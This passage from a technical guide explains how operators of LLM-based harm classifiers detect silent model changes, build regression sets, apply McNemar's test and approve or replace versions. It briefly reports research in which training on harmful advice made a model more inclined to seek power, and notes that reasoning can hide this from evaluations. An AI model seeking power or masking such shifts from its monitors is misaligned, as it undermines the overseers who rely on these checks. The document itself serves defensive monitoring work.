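| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No comparable case |
| Together AI (host) | 2–3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only a removal date for DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare the promised notice with the actual notice, the company gave half of what it had promised. The promises are in documentation that the companies can edit at any time, and none of the contracts guarantees a stable model. Preview models get even less notice, about two weeks at OpenAI and Google.

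Providers disclose changes to existing models less reliably than they announce new ones. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine providers they studied use version numbers or dates in model names and eight publish a changelog, but only two flag changes that affect safety. Some model names are reassigned to newer versions over time, and only two providers list which dated version each of these names currently refers to. Seven publish safety measurements, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one in the safety report. One researcher scored the providers from public documents, and a second checked the evidence. The results describe what outsiders can verify, so a provider may have careful internal controls that the study didn't capture.

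An operator therefore can't rely on the provider to announce every change that matters, and has to test for changes. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or competitive use in their terms, so the operator should read the terms before testing, and especially before publishing results.

### The same name a year later

Facchini's main experiment tested whether a dated model behaves the same after a year, using investment decisions rather than harm judgments. The model read a startup pitch and a short founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini sent 5,400 requests to "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" in September 2025 and sent exactly the same text again in September 2026. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, pronouns and university, so Facchini could measure how much these details affected the amount invested.

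Founders from elite universities received 0.47 standard deviations more money in 2025 and 0.37 more in 2026. An advantage of 0.30 for founders with French names disappeared between the two years. Facchini measured nine such effects, and together they changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test. When Facchini repeated the 2026 run five weeks later, the advantage for elite universities was almost the same, at 0.38.

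The evidence that the model changed is good but incomplete. The 2025 run didn't record which model answered, and Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model or only the way it ran.

The model agreed to invest in every case in both years, so only the amounts changed, and a log of yes/no decisions would not have recorded the change. A harm estimator's scores can also change while its verdicts stay the same, so an operator who can get scores should store and compare them as well as the verdicts.

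### Building and running a regression set

A regression set is a fixed collection of inputs that the estimator judges again on a schedule and after every announced change. It should include labelled harmful and harmless inputs, borderline cases and every input that has caused an incident. The operator should also run the set after changing the prompt, settings or parsing code.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) recommend dividing the test set by type of risk and giving each part its own limit, because an improvement in one part can hide a decline in another. In their example, a coding assistant must pass 95% of its database tests, format every structured output correctly and have no security violations. They acknowledge choosing the limits in their trial by intuition. An operator of a harm gate can reuse the limits on missed and wrongly stopped inputs that the gate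 had to meet when it was first approved.

An overall score can miss a large change in one trait. In a preliminary test by Kaplan, a model was trained on harmful medical advice. Its overall score for good behaviour on seven traits then fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but its score on one trait, not seeking resources or power for itself, fell by about 18 points.

Testing each category separately causes more false alarms. With 11 unrelated categories and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 43%. To account for this, Kübler and colleagues take the category with the strongest evidence of decline and simulate how strong that evidence would look by chance. They also test all the categories together, which works better when a small decline affects many of them.

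A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would also raise about 18 false alarms a year. It is better to test weekly, require a p-value below 0.001, and repeat the test before acting on an alarm. Judging 2,000 inputs a week takes 104,000 calls a year, which would cost about $1 to $430 at the prices quoted earlier for Jev and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Leaving out the most stable inputs shortens the test. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times at a low temperature on 12,032 questions and identified 5,604 whose mark never changed. Removing those cut the test by almost half, but it still included 86–89% of the changes caused by two methods of compressing the model. A shorter set is good for weekly checks, but the operator should run the whole set after an announced change, because a new model can also fail on a harmful request that the old one always caught.

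The fixed set gradually becomes less informative because staff adjust the prompt and threshold until the model judges the set's known problem cases correctly. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) therefore recommends testing each update on a fresh set too. For the shop, that set could be a few hundred newly labelled questions from the past month.

### A cheap alarm between full tests

Between full tests, an operator can check for changes by monitoring a few inputs on which the model is almost undecided. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for short inputs for which the two most likely first words of the reply are nearly tied. At temperature zero, the reply to such an input alternates between the two words, and a tiny change in the model can make it choose the same one every time.

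To find these inputs, they send many short texts three times each and keep those whose replies don't all start with the same word. They then record 50 replies to each of five of these inputs. Each later check takes three new replies per input and raises an alarm if the mix of words has changed too much. In tests on nine open models, the method gave a slightly retrained model a higher change score than an unchanged one 87% of the time, even when the retraining was a single step on one example.

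Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model twice its size. Hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents per service per year. The researchers monitored mostly inexpensive services, so the share of changed models may differ among leading commercial ones.

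If the service returns word probabilities, the operator can track those instead. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that these probabilities can also reveal a single step of retraining, but only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them.

Both methods can raise an alarm over changes that don't affect any harm verdict, and neither shows whether the gate has become worse. An alarm should therefore lead to a run of the full regression set, not an automatic shutdown.

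### Comparing the estimator with itself

To interpret a difference in a regression test, the operator has to know how much an unchanged model's results vary. Chishti and colleagues suspected a silent update when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote code that passed every test one day and failed one the next, but ordinary variation could explain a single failure equally well.

Kaplan distinguishes the two with a method borrowed from how laboratories calibrate instruments. Kaplan applied it to model behavior rather than harm labels, but most of the steps also work for a harm estimator.

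The method starts by running the same version twice and comparing the results. Any difference is noise, because the model hasn't changed. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings, using 180 questions about self-interest. The two runs typically differed by about three percentage points, and the difference looked statistically significant in two of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. Without this step, a three-point drop after an update could easily be mistaken for drift. Kaplan also found differences of up to about three points between servers running the same model, so the old and new versions should run on the same system if possible.

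The next step is to make a change of known size and check that the test detects it. Kaplan did this by varying the harmful share of the medical training data from none to all. A customer usually can't retrain a commercial judge, but can raise the gate's threshold by 0.02 or replace the verdicts on 5% of the inputs with those of a weaker model. The test needs more inputs, or more relevant ones, if it misses a change that would put the gate over its limits.

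Kaplan then calculates the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the self-interest questions, this change ranges from about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model. For a set of 35 harmful requests, it is 11 to 23 points, so a test on those requests could miss a large decline in refusals.

An operator can do the same calculation for verdicts. As Kübler and colleagues show, when two versions judge the same inputs and neither is stricter overall, the standard error of the net shift is the square root of the share of changed verdicts divided by the number of inputs. With 2,000 inputs and 2% of verdicts changing, that is:

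√(0.02 / 2,000) = 0.0032, or 0.32 percentage points

The smallest shift the test would reliably detect is then 0.9 points, or about 18 verdicts. Halving it would take 8,000 inputs.

A result of "no change" should state how large a change could have been missed. Suppose 22 verdicts change from "harmful" to "safe" and 18 change the other way. The net shift is four verdicts toward "safe", with a 90% confidence interval from about −6 to 14, so a net loosening of up to 0.7 points could have gone undetected. That may be acceptable for the shop, but it is much too large for the agent that can delete company data, which is allowed to miss only one harmful action in 1,000.

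These figures apply only to the settings used in the test. Reasoning before an answer can hide the effects of harmful training. In Kaplan's test with three-quarters harmful answers, it hid a 30-point drop in the self-interest score. In a separate experiment, only about 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop from 21 points to 5. The operator should test with reasoning on and off if the model allows both, and at any other reasoning level the gate might use.

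### Checking both the net shift and the turnover

Suppose a regression set has 2,000 inputs. When the old version judges them twice, its verdicts differ on 40 inputs (2%). When the new version judges them, 45 verdicts change from the old version's "harmful" to "safe" and 25 change from "safe" to "harmful".

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, shows whether the change has a direction. It ignores the 1,930 inputs whose verdict stayed the same. If the new version is neither stricter nor more lenient overall, each changed verdict is equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

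(45 − 25)² / (45 + 25) = 5.7

A value this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02), so the new version is probably more lenient.

Now suppose that 60 verdicts change in each direction. McNemar's statistic is zero, so the test detects no difference, but 120 verdicts have changed. That is 6% of the verdicts, three times the rate at which the old version's verdicts change between runs. The 80 additional changes amount to more than six standard errors, so they aren't noise.

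The operator can estimate how much of the turnover is real by also running the new version twice. Subtracting the average of the two versions' self-disagreement rates from the turnover gives the average squared change in the inputs' flag probabilities. If the new version also disagrees with itself on 2% of inputs, the difference is 6% − 2% = 4%. Complete reversals on 80 inputs, between always "harmful" and always "safe", would give this result. If the changes were partial, they must have affected more than 80 inputs.

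Kübler and colleagues argue against judging a new version by its turnover alone. They point out that some answers change even when the model doesn't. Comparing the old version with itself shows how much of this turnover to expect. They also point out that a compressed Llama model changed 8.7% of its marks without becoming less accurate, which is a good reason not to reject a new version just because its turnover is high. But turnover still matters, because every reversed verdict can make work for a gate's operator.

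Balanced changes can also hide a serious decline. If the 60 inputs that now pass are all harmful and the 60 that the gate now stops are all harmless, the new version makes 120 more errors while flagging the same number of inputs. The operator should run McNemar's test separately on inputs labelled harmful and inputs labelled harmless. The test would then detect the decline, because all 60 changes among the harmful inputs would be in the wrong direction.

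### Approving a new version

The operator should first change only the model. If the prompt or parsing code must change too, the operator should first test the old model with those changes, so that any difference has one possible cause.

Both versions then judge the whole regression set at least twice. They should also judge the same live traffic for a few weeks, with only the old version's verdicts taking effect. The shop gets about 280 questions a day, so four weeks would provide nearly 8,000 comparisons.

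The most important changes to inspect are harmful inputs that the old version stopped and the new version passes. Many changed verdicts will be noise. In the example with 70 changes, about 40 would be expected from rerunning the old version alone. Running each changed input five more times on both versions usually shows which changes are real. Someone should read every harmful input that now passes consistently and note its subject. Ten unrelated misses may be tolerable for the shop, but ten misses about mixing chemicals suggest a specific weakness that customers will keep finding. For a gate that protects information about weapons, a single consistent miss could justify rejecting the new version.

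If the estimator returns scores, the operator needs to fit the threshold again on labelled inputs. One method is to score 1,000 harmful inputs and use the fifth-lowest score as the threshold. Four of the 1,000 then get through, and the operator can be at least 95% confident that the miss rate on similar inputs is below 1%. If the operator used the tenth-lowest score instead, only nine would get through, but the true miss rate would exceed 1% almost half the time. A limit of 0.1% requires the lowest score out of 3,000. The operator then applies the threshold to labelled harmless inputs to see how many it would wrongly stop. If it would stop too many, the new version isn't good enough for this gate, because no threshold can keep both error rates low enough.

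The operator should check verdicts as well as scores, because an effect can move from one to the other. When Facchini compared an old DeepSeek model with its successor, the extra money for funded founders from elite universities fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. But the new model funded founders from elite universities much more often than the old one had, and the gap in funding rates between them and other founders grew from 7 to 33 percentage points.

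The new version also has to pass the repeatability test from the original approval. Its verdicts may vary more between runs than the old version's did, especially if it no longer accepts a temperature of zero or reasons for longer before giving a verdict.

A new version that passes can start with a small share of the traffic. The old version should stay available, and the person on duty should be able to switch back to it without changing any code. It helps to decide in advance what will trigger the switch back, such as one confirmed miss of a destructive command or twice the expected number of wrongly stopped questions.

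The provider can replace the model behind a moving name overnight, without this procedure. The operator then learns of the change from the weekly test or the alarm, when the unapproved version is already making decisions. A gate that controls irreversible actions should switch to an approved fallback while the operator investigates. The shop could keep using the changed model in the meantime if the first results show no large increase in missed harmful questions.

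### When the old model is no longer available

Operators should expect to lose access to the model they approved. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. By September 2026, the providers had retired two of them, and the host had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of the fourth, GPT-4.1, for January 2027.

After a provider retires a model, the operator can no longer run it beside its replacement. As soon as the retirement is announced, the operator should therefore run the old model about ten times on the regression set and at least twice on a large sample of recent traffic, and save every verdict, score and reply. The operator can later use these records to compare flag probabilities and turnover. There will be no record of how the old model would have judged any input left out of these runs, so the operator should lean towards including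 more inputs.

Another host may offer the model for longer. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service planned to keep offering Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own service, and one of Cohere's models for 11 months after Cohere did. Moving to another host can give the operator time for a proper comparison, but the operator has to test the model again there because hosts may use different number formats or add filters, as Microsoft's Azure does by default for OpenAI's models.

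Sixty days' notice is enough for this procedure if the labelled inputs already exist. Two or three weeks is too short for the four-week live comparison, and three days is barely enough to run the regression set. An operator who depends on a service with such short notice should keep a second estimator approved at all times. A downloaded classifier is a good choice because no provider can withdraw it. It should be run on the regression set on the same schedule as the main estimator, so that its approval is still valid when the gate has to switch to it.

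If no approved estimator is left, the gate should follow its rule for inputs without a verdict. Until the operator approved a replacement, an agent would have to wait for a person before deleting anything, and the shop's chatbot would answer questions about chemicals with a standard safety warning.
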